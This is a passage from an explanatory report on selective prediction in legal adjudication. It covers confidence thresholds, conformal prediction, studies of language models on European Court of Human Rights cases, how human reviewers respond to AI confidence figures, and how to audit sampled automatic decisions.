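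Only the last column differs. The supplied law should include authorities on both sides, because a one-sided selection could make any model confident. Researchers should also record token probability, stated confidence and sampling agreement for every file, since one measure may respond to contested law when another doesn't. They should then run each file again with the parties in reverse order.

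The main result would be the AUROC for ranking contested files as less certain than settled ones when the model is given the law. At 0.5, escalating files by uncertainty would find contested cases no better than choosing files at random. With 100 files of each kind, the margin of error around 0.5 is about 0.08 either way, which is small enough to detect a useful signal but too large to rank similar models. The panel would have to make 1,400 decisions, which would take about 1,400 hours at an hour each.

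A model's confidence should also identify hard claims better than a simple rule does, such as sending a judge every claim that depends on a vague word like "unreasonable". The rule needs no model, and an agency can explain it to a claimant.

The agency has a further problem if the model, once given the relevant law, becomes as confident on contested cases as on settled ones. Every improvement to the agency's search system would then make the model more confident on contested cases, so fewer of them would reach a judge.

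## Setting the threshold for human decision

An agency can use a confidence figure that doesn't show which legal questions are contested, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. It can let the system decide only the cases above a confidence threshold, which is called selective prediction. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with the effort of a human review.

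### The cost rule

Suppose that a review by a human adjudicator costs $C_{\text{rev}}$, that a wrong decision costs $C_{\text{err}}$, and that the system's confidence $c$ is accurate. An automatic decision is then wrong with probability $1-c$, so its expected cost is $(1-c)\,C_{\text{err}}$. A review costs $C_{\text{rev}}$ whatever the confidence. The automatic decision is cheaper when

$$(1-c)\,C_{\text{err}} < C_{\text{rev}}, \quad\text{so}\quad c > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{rev}}}{C_{\text{err}}}$$

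If a wrong decision costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, and if it costs as much as 100, the threshold is 0.99. Saka (2026), who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, applies this rule to legal decisions in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970). In *Commit or Abstain?*, the break-even cost $k$ for requiring two models to agree is the same kind of ratio.

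The rule works only if the confidence figure is calibrated. In the hundred-case example, the first model answered 60 cases at 0.95 and got 80% of them right. An agency that trusted the 0.95 would expect each automatic decision to cost 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as a review. The real expected cost is 0.20 × 20 = 4. Deciding all 60 cases automatically would therefore cost the agency 240, while having people review them would cost 60. At 80% accuracy, automatic decisions are worthwhile only if an error costs less than five reviews.

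The threshold should also depend on the outcome when some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly refusing benefits is 20 times as bad as having a person review the claim, and wrongly granting them is 5 times as bad, the system needs a confidence of 0.95 to refuse a claim without review but only 0.80 to grant one.

The formula assumes that the adjudicator is always right. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the expected cost of the adjudicator's mistakes to the cost of review. If adjudicators get 5% of escalated cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, and the threshold falls to 0.90.

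Staffing may set the threshold instead. Suppose an agency can review only 200 of every 1,000 claims, and the system's confidence is below 0.85 on exactly 200 of them. The threshold is then 0.85 in practice, which would be right only if an error cost about 6.7 times as much as a review. If the agency believes an error costs 20 times as much, it is letting the system decide claims that it ought to review.

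No statistical method can determine the cost of an error. If an agency counts only its own expenses, such as appeals, and ignores claimants' losses, such as rent they couldn't pay because of the error, it will set its threshold too low.

### Risk-coverage curves

Before choosing a threshold, an agency can test every possible one on past cases. It sorts the cases by the system's confidence and lets the system decide only the highest-ranked case, then the top two, and so on. At each step it records the coverage and the risk, meaning the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

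Take ten invented cases with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The system is wrong in the cases at 0.97, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. These are some of the points on its curve:

| Lowest confidence that the system decides | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
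| 0.80 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

One confident mistake makes the risk jump at low coverage, so a stricter threshold isn't always safer in a small sample. The area under the curve, which is the average risk over all ten possible thresholds, is 0.22 here. Sorting the cases at random would give 0.40 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 0.11.

Risk is easily confused with the escaped-error rate, which is the share of all cases in which the system issued a wrong decision without human review. At a threshold of 0.90, the risk is 1 in 6 but the escaped-error rate is 1 in 10. The escaped-error rate equals coverage times risk, so it is low whenever the system decides very few cases, even if many of those decisions are wrong.

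The choice of confidence measure can greatly affect how many questions a model can decide at the low error rates a court would want. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two measures for a small model, Qwen-7B, on science questions. One was based on the likelihood of the answer's text, and the other had the model check its own answers. When the model had to decide 80% of the questions, switching from the likelihood score to self-checking cut the error rate from 37% to 27%. With the error rate limited to 10%, the switch raised the share of questions the model could decide from 0.9% to 46.3%. The improvement was much smaller on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

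### Conformal prediction

A risk-coverage curve describes past cases. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases to give a guarantee about new ones. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) begin with a simple version called split conformal prediction. A benefits agency could apply it as follows:

1. The agency sets aside 99 decided claims that nobody used to train the model.
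2. For each claim, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. A high score means that the model thought the correct outcome unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose that this score is 0.70.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome whose score would be 0.70 or lower, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30.

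If the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "eligible" and 0.20 to "not eligible", only "eligible" remains and the system decides the claim. If the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, both outcomes remain and the claim goes to a person.

The remaining outcomes are guaranteed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model leaves both outcomes remaining more often, so more claims go to people.

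The 90% guarantee applies to all claims together, so more than 10% of the automatic decisions could be wrong. When both outcomes remain, the correct one is always among them, so every failure falls on the claims that the system decides. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claims keep both outcomes and 400 keep one. The guarantee allows about 100 failures, all among the 400, so about a quarter of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

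A related method, risk control, limits the error rate among the decided cases directly. The agency tries different thresholds on past cases, counts the errors at each one and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It then uses the lowest threshold whose bound stays within its limit. If the system decided 300 past cases and got 6 wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 3.9%, which satisfies a 5% limit. If it decided only 30 cases and got none wrong, the bound is 9.5%, which exceeds the limit.

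### When future cases differ from past ones

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones, or more precisely that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Legal caseloads often break this assumption, such as when a recession changes who files for unemployment, a legislature amends the statute, or a vendor updates its model. The score of 0.70 in the example would then be based on outdated conditions.

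Even a change in the mix of cases can push the error rate above its limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small language models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. When they set a single threshold for all questions and then changed the proportions of different kinds of question, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting thresholds by topic and difficulty removed the failures for two of the models on a set of science questions, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the same two models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit for some groups.

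An agency can also keep updating the threshold. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system that learns from each human decision, corrects the model's predictions and recalculates when to escalate. It needed 25–81% fewer human decisions than the alternatives on tasks such as spotting hate speech and workplace hazards. People decide only some of the cases, and those aren't typical, so the system gives those cases different weights to compensate.

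*Careful Judge* still assumes a stable stream of cases and a human who is always right, but a court has neither. If two adjudicators would decide the same pay-cut claim differently, the system learns the view of whichever one received it.

### Average guarantees and individual cases

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to any particular claimant. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims depend on settled law and 100 on contested law. If the method keeps the correct outcome in 97% of the settled claims and 27% of the contested ones, it keeps the correct outcome in 900 of the 1,000 claims, which meets the guarantee.

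*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about patients. A doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but Barber and colleagues explain that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. An agency may never have seen a claim with exactly these facts, and without such assumptions it can't rule out that the correct outcome differs from that of every similar claim. The only safe option is then to keep every possible outcome, which sends every case to a person.

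Guaranteeing the result for every group above a certain size is hardly easier. To guarantee 95% for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases, a method can aim for 99.5% overall, because even if all the failures fell on one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. This crude approach makes the predictions very vague, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

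Guarantees for a few groups named in advance are more practical. Singh and colleagues tested them on 15 datasets from outside law, such as credit card fraud and equipment failure, where one outcome was rarer than the other. With a single cut-off meant to include the correct outcome in 90% of cases, the predictions included it in only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. Using a separate cut-off for each outcome raised that figure to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases sent to people from 12.5% to 38.3%.

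An agency could set separate cut-offs for grants and refusals, or for different kinds of claim. It could set a separate cut-off for contested claims only if it could recognise them beforehand, in which case it would send them to a judge instead.

### Selective prediction on European Court cases in 2024

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of selective prediction in legal language processing. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which have the weakness described earlier that the court itself writes the facts. The programs had to predict which of 14 articles of the Convention a state had violated, or which the applicant said it had violated.

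*BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) treated legal predictions with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain. ChatGPT then rewrote the flagged passages in heavier legal language, which raised accuracy on them by up to 27%. It was told to improve the legal vocabulary or extend the sentences, not to find new facts, so the gain mostly shows how much the classifier depended on style. The classifier did worst on plain writing, which is how people without lawyers tend to write.

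Santosh and colleagues compared five classifiers from the BERT family, which are far weaker than current language models. They combined each with four confidence measures and four training methods. The simplest confidence measure was the probability the model gave to its answer. The other three used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network ten times on the same case with different random parts switched off each time. If the probability barely changes between runs, confidence is high.

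Dropout helped the most. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for predicting the court's findings with ordinary training. The last column uses the dropout measure that Santosh and colleagues found slightly better than the other two.

| Classifier | Text it learned from first | One run | Ten runs with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General English | 19.8 | 13.8 |
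| InCaseLawBERT | US and Indian law | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| LegalBERT | European, UK and US law | 15.4 | 10.1 |
| LexLM, base | Law from several jurisdictions | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| LexLM, large | Law from several jurisdictions | 22.8 | 10.3 |

Santosh and colleagues also recommend a training penalty called the confident error regulariser. It compares pairs of training cases and penalises the model for being more confident about the one with the larger error. They report that this improved every measure on average, but the detailed results show a small effect. For predicting the court's findings, the area averaged over all classifiers and confidence measures fell from 13.4 to 13.0, but for LegalBERT it rose from 11.5 to 12.2. A penalty aimed directly at calibration error made results worse, as did training the model with an extra option to abstain.

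Santosh and colleagues conclude that a model should be pretrained on varied legal text, without too much from the court it will be tested on. LegalBERT and LexLM, which were pretrained on documents from the European Court, were more overconfident on average than InCaseLawBERT, which was not. They suspect that the models had picked up accidental patterns in the court's wording. The finding is fragile, though, because with ordinary training LegalBERT had the lowest average area of the five models.

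The study doesn't give an agency a threshold, because it reports areas and rankings, not how many cases a system could decide at a given error rate. The averages are also hard to interpret, because each of the five rarest articles was violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases, and a model can be right about those articles almost every time by answering "no violation". Dropout requires access to the network, so a court that uses a hosted model can't apply it.

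### Two language models and a word count

Saka tested newer models on the same collection of cases with a simpler question, whether the court found at least one violation. Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, the facts of 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. Each model returned an overall probability of a violation and a score for every paragraph. For comparison, Saka trained a simple statistical classifier on 9,000 earlier cases. It uses only the presence of words and word pairs, so it can't apply any law.

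The word-count classifier did about as well as the language models. The AUROC for ranking cases with a violation above those without was 0.830 for Opus, 0.851 for GPT-5.5 and 0.837 for the classifier. With 200 cases, differences this small could easily be chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to the language models, which had no training cases. Still, if word counts can predict the result this well, much of the signal probably comes from how the court words its facts.

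The language models' own probabilities were not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.158 for Opus and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. Saka then tried a pipeline that combines the paragraph scores using several formulas, and the ECE rose to 0.457 and 0.463.

This happened in the case of an elderly man who had tried to establish that he was the father of a child whose mother wanted to take the child abroad. The national courts rejected his claim as out of time without considering his reasons, and the European Court found a violation. Opus gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. One of the formulas turned these scores into a 0.12 probability of a violation. It starts from the base rate of violations in the training cases, 89.8%, and counts every paragraph that scores below that rate as evidence against a violation, which five of the nine did.

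Saka attributes the damage to probabilities being pulled towards the more common outcome, but in this case the formula pulled them towards the less common one. It did the same for most cases in a later test, giving 96% of them a violation probability of 0.000.

### Errors among the automatic decisions

Saka next used conformal prediction, at the 90% setting, to choose which of the 200 cases each system would decide. The pipeline in this test leaves out one formula that had ranked cases barely better than chance. Saka doesn't report the figures in the last column, which are the escaped-error rate divided by coverage.

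| System | Coverage | Escaped errors, share of all cases | Wrong, share of automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
| Opus 4.8 with the pipeline | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 with the pipeline | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |
| Word counts with the pipeline | 59.4% | 9.4% | 16% |

Saka concludes that the pipeline made the language models safer, because people caught more of the errors and fewer got through. But it also decided fewer than half as many cases, and a larger share of its decisions were wrong.

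Sending more of Opus's cases to people at random would have let fewer errors escape than the pipeline did. If a court randomly selected enough of the cases that Opus alone had decided and sent them to people, bringing coverage down to 21.5%, the escaped-error rate would fall in proportion, from 7.3% to about 3.1%. The pipeline's rate was 4.7%.

None of the five systems comes close to the 95% accuracy that the cost rule requires when one error is weighted the same as 20 reviews. Their accuracy rates also come from a sample that is half violations and half non-violations, so they aren't the rates a court would see on its own caseload.

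### The 96.8% result

The headline result comes from a tuned version of the system. It adjusts the probabilities, sets separate thresholds for the two outcomes and uses risk control to keep the error rate among automatic decisions below 5%. On 1,000 cases, it decided 14.0% at an accuracy of 96.8%, and the escaped-error rate was 0.5%. (The abstract calls this 0.5% "of errors", but the paper's own definition makes it a share of all cases.)

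This result appears to come from word counts, not a language model. Saka states that Opus and GPT-5.5 scored only the 200 cases in the balanced sample, and that every comparison involving them used that sample. The paper does not name the source of the tuned system's scores, but it describes only the word-count classifier as scoring all 1,000 cases. The 96.8% is therefore no evidence that a language model's confidence can select cases safely.

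The accuracy also has to be compared with the base rate. The court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases, so a program that always answers "violation" would be right 89.8% of the time. The untuned version that Saka uses for comparison did worse, deciding 29.1% of the cases with 85.9% accuracy. The tuned system's 96.8% accuracy is an improvement on the base rate, since its 3.2% error rate is about a third of the 10.2% from always answering "violation". But part of the increase from 85.9% to 96.8% reflects the untuned version's low accuracy.

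Saka reports that 96.3% of the tuned system's would-be errors went to people, while sending 86% of the cases to people at random would catch about 86% of the errors. The reported figures also imply that the system would have been wrong in roughly 12–15% of cases if it had decided them all, so it predicted no better than always giving the same answer.

Base rates also change what the confidence figures mean. Suppose a model that is well calibrated on the balanced sample gives a case a 0.60 probability of a violation, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the full set, violations outnumber the other cases by 8.8 to 1, so the odds become about 13 to 1 and the probability 0.93. A threshold chosen on one set would be badly wrong on the other.

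### The rare outcome

The system exceeded the error limit in only 1.5% of Saka's random splits for the common outcome, but in 46% of them for the rare outcome, "no violation". Saka attributes this to having about 75 "no violation" cases in each split. The number was probably smaller, because 10.2% of 1,000 cases is about 102, and half of that is 51.

Using more cases hardly helped, because the balanced sample had already included 100 of the 102. Saka reports the same 46% failure rate for that sample. An agency that grants most claims would also have few past refusals, the decisions for which claimants most need protection. It would have to collect many more refusals before automating any, or leave them all to people.

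The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because an agency has to set its threshold on past cases and apply it to future ones. Saka repeatedly divided the 1,000 cases at random, set the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. According to Santosh and colleagues, the test cases in this collection all date from 2017 to 2019, so the two halves were alike by design.

### What the result would mean for 1,000 cases

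If the published figures held in practice, the system would decide about 140 of 1,000 cases and get about 5 of those wrong, and people would decide the other 860. If the system instead answered "violation" in 140 cases picked at random, it would get about 14 wrong.

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the system's 860 reviews and 5 errors cost 860 + 5 × 20 = 960. Full human review would cost 1,000 if the reviewers made no mistakes, so the system saves 4%. If an error costs more than about 28 times as much as a review, full human review is cheaper.

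An average accuracy of 96.8% doesn't show that all 140 decisions were worth automating either. If 100 of them had a 99% chance of being right and the other 40 had a 91% chance, the average would be about 97%. But automating each of those 40 would have an expected cost of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, nearly twice the cost of a review, so they should have gone to a person. The cost rule has to be applied to each case because the limit on errors constrains only the average.

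Running a language model on every case would add to the cost. Saka suggests limiting this with a cascade in which the clearest cases are decided from word counts, the doubtful ones go to a language model, and people decide whatever is still uncertain. Saka did not test this arrangement. The language model's thresholds would have to be set on past cases that could not be decided from word counts, because these are harder than the caseload as a whole.

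## Reviewing escalated cases and auditing the rest

A threshold divides the caseload between people and the system. The agency must then decide what to show reviewers of escalated cases and how to find mistakes in the cases nobody reviews.

### Showing reviewers a confidence figure

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles in an experiment published in 2026 as *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and made half of them wrong. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high confidence when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

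| | Label fitted | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 12% | 32% |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 86% |

The percentages in the last two rows are approximate conversions of the published odds. Everyone got the same puzzles with the same labels, so a difference in difficulty between the two groups of puzzles may also have affected the comparison.

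The bottom-right figure matters most for escalation, because reviewers get the low-confidence cases. In this experiment, people mostly ignored correct answers labeled low-confidence, so showing reviewers the system's answer on an escalated case may add little. The opposite risk, accepting a confident wrong answer, is greater where a person reviews every decision.

People also disagree about what counts as low confidence. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) quotes participants who made up their own rules. One became sceptical below 50%, another started checking below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. A fourth relied on the AI regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer. Two adjudicators could easily treat the same confidence score of 0.45 differently.

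Presenting a model's confidence more clearly helps only partly. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people matched their reliance to the model's confidence better when they saw it as a calibrated frequency, such as "right in 8 of 10 similar cases". But showing uncertainty didn't stop them from switching to wrong answers.

The system's certainty also affects how sure reviewers feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was highly certain. The effect is small, but it means a reviewer's confidence isn't an independent check on the system's.

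Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran the closest test to legal reasoning in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They asked 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and count the beans in two photographs of jars, with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got reasoning without a stated answer. These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally they followed good advice less often too. Only the plain warning improved their judgment about when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting had the least effect, perhaps because a model can be uncertain about a word without being uncertain about the answer.

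Other research is scarce. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how AI systems communicate confidence, which averaged 151 participants each.

### Showing reviewers a set of outcomes

Conformal prediction gives the reviewer a list of outcomes that the system couldn't rule out. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the list alone doesn't show how to decide, because it doesn't rank the outcomes by likelihood.

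One of their examples can be adapted to a benefits claim. Suppose that half of all claimants get reduced benefits, a third get none and a sixth get full benefits. For one claim, the system returns the set "none or full" with a 95% guarantee. Reviewers could reasonably use this in at least three ways:

- A reviewer who goes by the base rates will consider "none" twice as likely as "full" (0.63 against 0.32) and refuse the claim.
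- A reviewer who treats the two outcomes as equally likely will have no reason to prefer either.
- A reviewer who wants to avoid the worst possible mistake, and thinks that a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment, will grant full benefits.

A calibrated probability would avoid this problem only for a reviewer who has no information the model lacks. An adjudicator who has questioned the claimant has other information, so the model's probability is no longer the right one for them to act on.

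Experiments show that prediction sets can still help people answer accurately. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. A third got no help, a third always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal set that grew when the model was less certain. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. People were most accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% with the top three answers.

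However, the model alone would have scored 67.2% on the emotion task, and it also outscored the people it was helping on the name task. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but an agency wouldn't escalate those cases. The tasks had 10 or 20 possible answers, so a set could rule out most of them. If a claim has only two outcomes, the set for an escalated case always contains both, and the reviewer learns only that the system was unsure. Sets are more likely to be useful when a reviewer has to choose among many precedents or articles of a convention.

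*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports another large experiment, in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could also pick a label outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could go outside the set sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. A court could hardly require judges to choose from the system's list, because they then couldn't correct the system when the list was wrong.

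### Judges and other experts

The best evidence on judges concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend if released. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews this research, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The review concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too heavily on such scores. But judges may respond differently to a confidence figure, which estimates whether a legal answer is right rather than how a person will behave.

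The review describes research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Escalation therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer has useful information that the system lacks and gives it the right weight.

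Explaining a model's prediction may make judges more confident in it without helping them tell whether it is right. *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) surveyed 138 people with legal training about a model's predicted decisions. The judges among them became markedly more confident in a prediction after they saw which features had driven it, while some other groups' confidence hardly changed.

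Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the experts were Greek teachers. When the original mark was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from the objective mark if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given the original. An adjudicator who reviews an AI's wrongful refusals might likewise correct them too little.

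When the reviewer sees the system's answer also matters. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 Spanish laypeople judged whether defendants were guilty and were given wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when they saw the advice before making their own judgment. A court can easily apply this by having the reviewer record a decision before opening the system's answer.

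Public acceptance of human review is not evidence that the review works. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a machine's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even if the review was cursory.

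### Law students and invented citations

Reviewers may check more carefully once an AI has misled them. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students alongside their audit of models on Indian contract law. Of these students, 160 had come across invented citations several times, 140 occasionally and 80 never. On a five-point scale of how often they checked citations by hand, students who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2, while those who never had averaged 2.8.

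This doesn't show that bad experiences make students careful, because the cause could run the other way. A student who never checks citations will rarely discover that one is invented, and so will report never having met any. Students who use AI more may also meet more invented citations and have more reason to check. John and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so they couldn't see which came first, and they acknowledge that the survey doesn't establish cause. The students also rated their own habits and were a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

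Knowing the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make students check AI output consistently. In the same survey, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 52.6% reported checking AI output only "sometimes". Most (71.1%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

### Sampling the decisions nobody reviewed

Reviewers never see a wrong decision that the system made with high confidence. Appeals reveal some of these mistakes, but only when the losing party notices and can afford to object. To estimate how many there are, the agency has to draw a random sample of automatic decisions and have people decide those cases again.

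Suppose that a share $p$ of the automatic decisions is wrong. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Decisions checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 5% |
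| 299 | 1% |

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If 2% of the decisions were wrong, auditors who checked 25 would find no errors 60% of the time. Finding one error in 299 decisions, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ clean checks. Under the cost rule, if an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the error rate has to stay below 5%, and 59 clean checks are enough to support that. If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the limit is 1%, and the agency needs 299 clean checks. The agency has to restart the checks after any change that could affect accuracy, such as a new model version or an amended statute.

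Auditing can use up everything that automation saves. In the earlier example based on Saka's results, the system decided 140 of 1,000 cases and saved the equivalent of 40 reviews. If the audit comes too late to correct the mistakes it finds, checking more than 40 of the 140 decisions takes more reviews than the system saves. Even if 40 checks found no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 7.2%. To get a tighter bound without using up the savings, the agency would have to spread one audit over several thousand cases and assume that nothing important changed in the meantime.

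Software could do some of the checking, but the bound would then have to allow for errors the software misses. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught 84.4% of planted citation errors. If a checker with that detection rate found no errors in 299 decisions, the upper bound would be about 1.2% instead of 1%. The bound would be higher still for wrong page numbers, which GPT-5 often missed, and it would not cover mistakes that don't involve citations.

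Human auditors should decide each case without seeing the system's answer, for the same reason that reviewers should. Having two auditors read each file independently also helps identify contested law. If they disagree, the system has decided a case on which adjudicators differ, though it may not have made a mistake. The share of such files in the sample gives a rough estimate of how many contested cases never reached a judge.

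### Separate samples for rare kinds of case

A random sample of the whole caseload can miss a serious problem in a small part of it. Suppose the system decides 10,000 claims, 50 of which depend on a recently amended rule, and it gets 40 of those 50 wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 0.4%. A random sample of 299 claims would include one or two of the 50 on average, and would have a 30% chance of including none of the 40 errors. In that case, the agency would report an error rate below 1%, although four in five claimants under the amended rule had received a wrong decision.

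The agency therefore needs a separate sample for each kind of case it is worried about, such as claims under new law, refusals, or claims from people who don't speak the court's language. Bounding the error rate at 5% takes 59 checks that find no errors in each group, whatever the group's size, unless the sample would include much of the group. Twelve groups would need 708 checks. There are only 50 claims under the amended rule, so the simplest solution is to have people decide them all.

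### How existing systems divide the work

The Estonian plan described earlier would have sorted cases by the value of the claim. Other systems limit the kind of case or leave every decision to a person. techyes' *Ai judges arbitration* (2026), a repost of a news article, describes an arbitration system that takes only disputes decided entirely on documents. A human takes part at every stage, including the final award. Anyone can check whether a dispute meets the documents-only condition, and a model's overconfidence can't affect that check. But the condition doesn't separate easy disputes from hard ones, since one decided on documents can still raise an open question of law.

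*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested AI assistance on a much larger scale in Pakistan. The study randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training tailored to it, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and drafting, and still decided the cases themselves. In a district with the median share of judges who had both the assistant and the tailored training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly, but they don't measure mistakes that nobody appealed.

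The tailored training also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as improving a text, where they can easily check the result. Dividing the work by how easy the output is to check doesn't depend on the model's confidence being well calibrated.

A person who reviews every decision may still approve drafts without reading them properly. An agency can test for this by using the design of the Greek experiment, putting drafts with known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. It would withdraw any drafts they leave uncorrected before those reach a claimant. By the same formula, if reviewers correct all of 59 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind.
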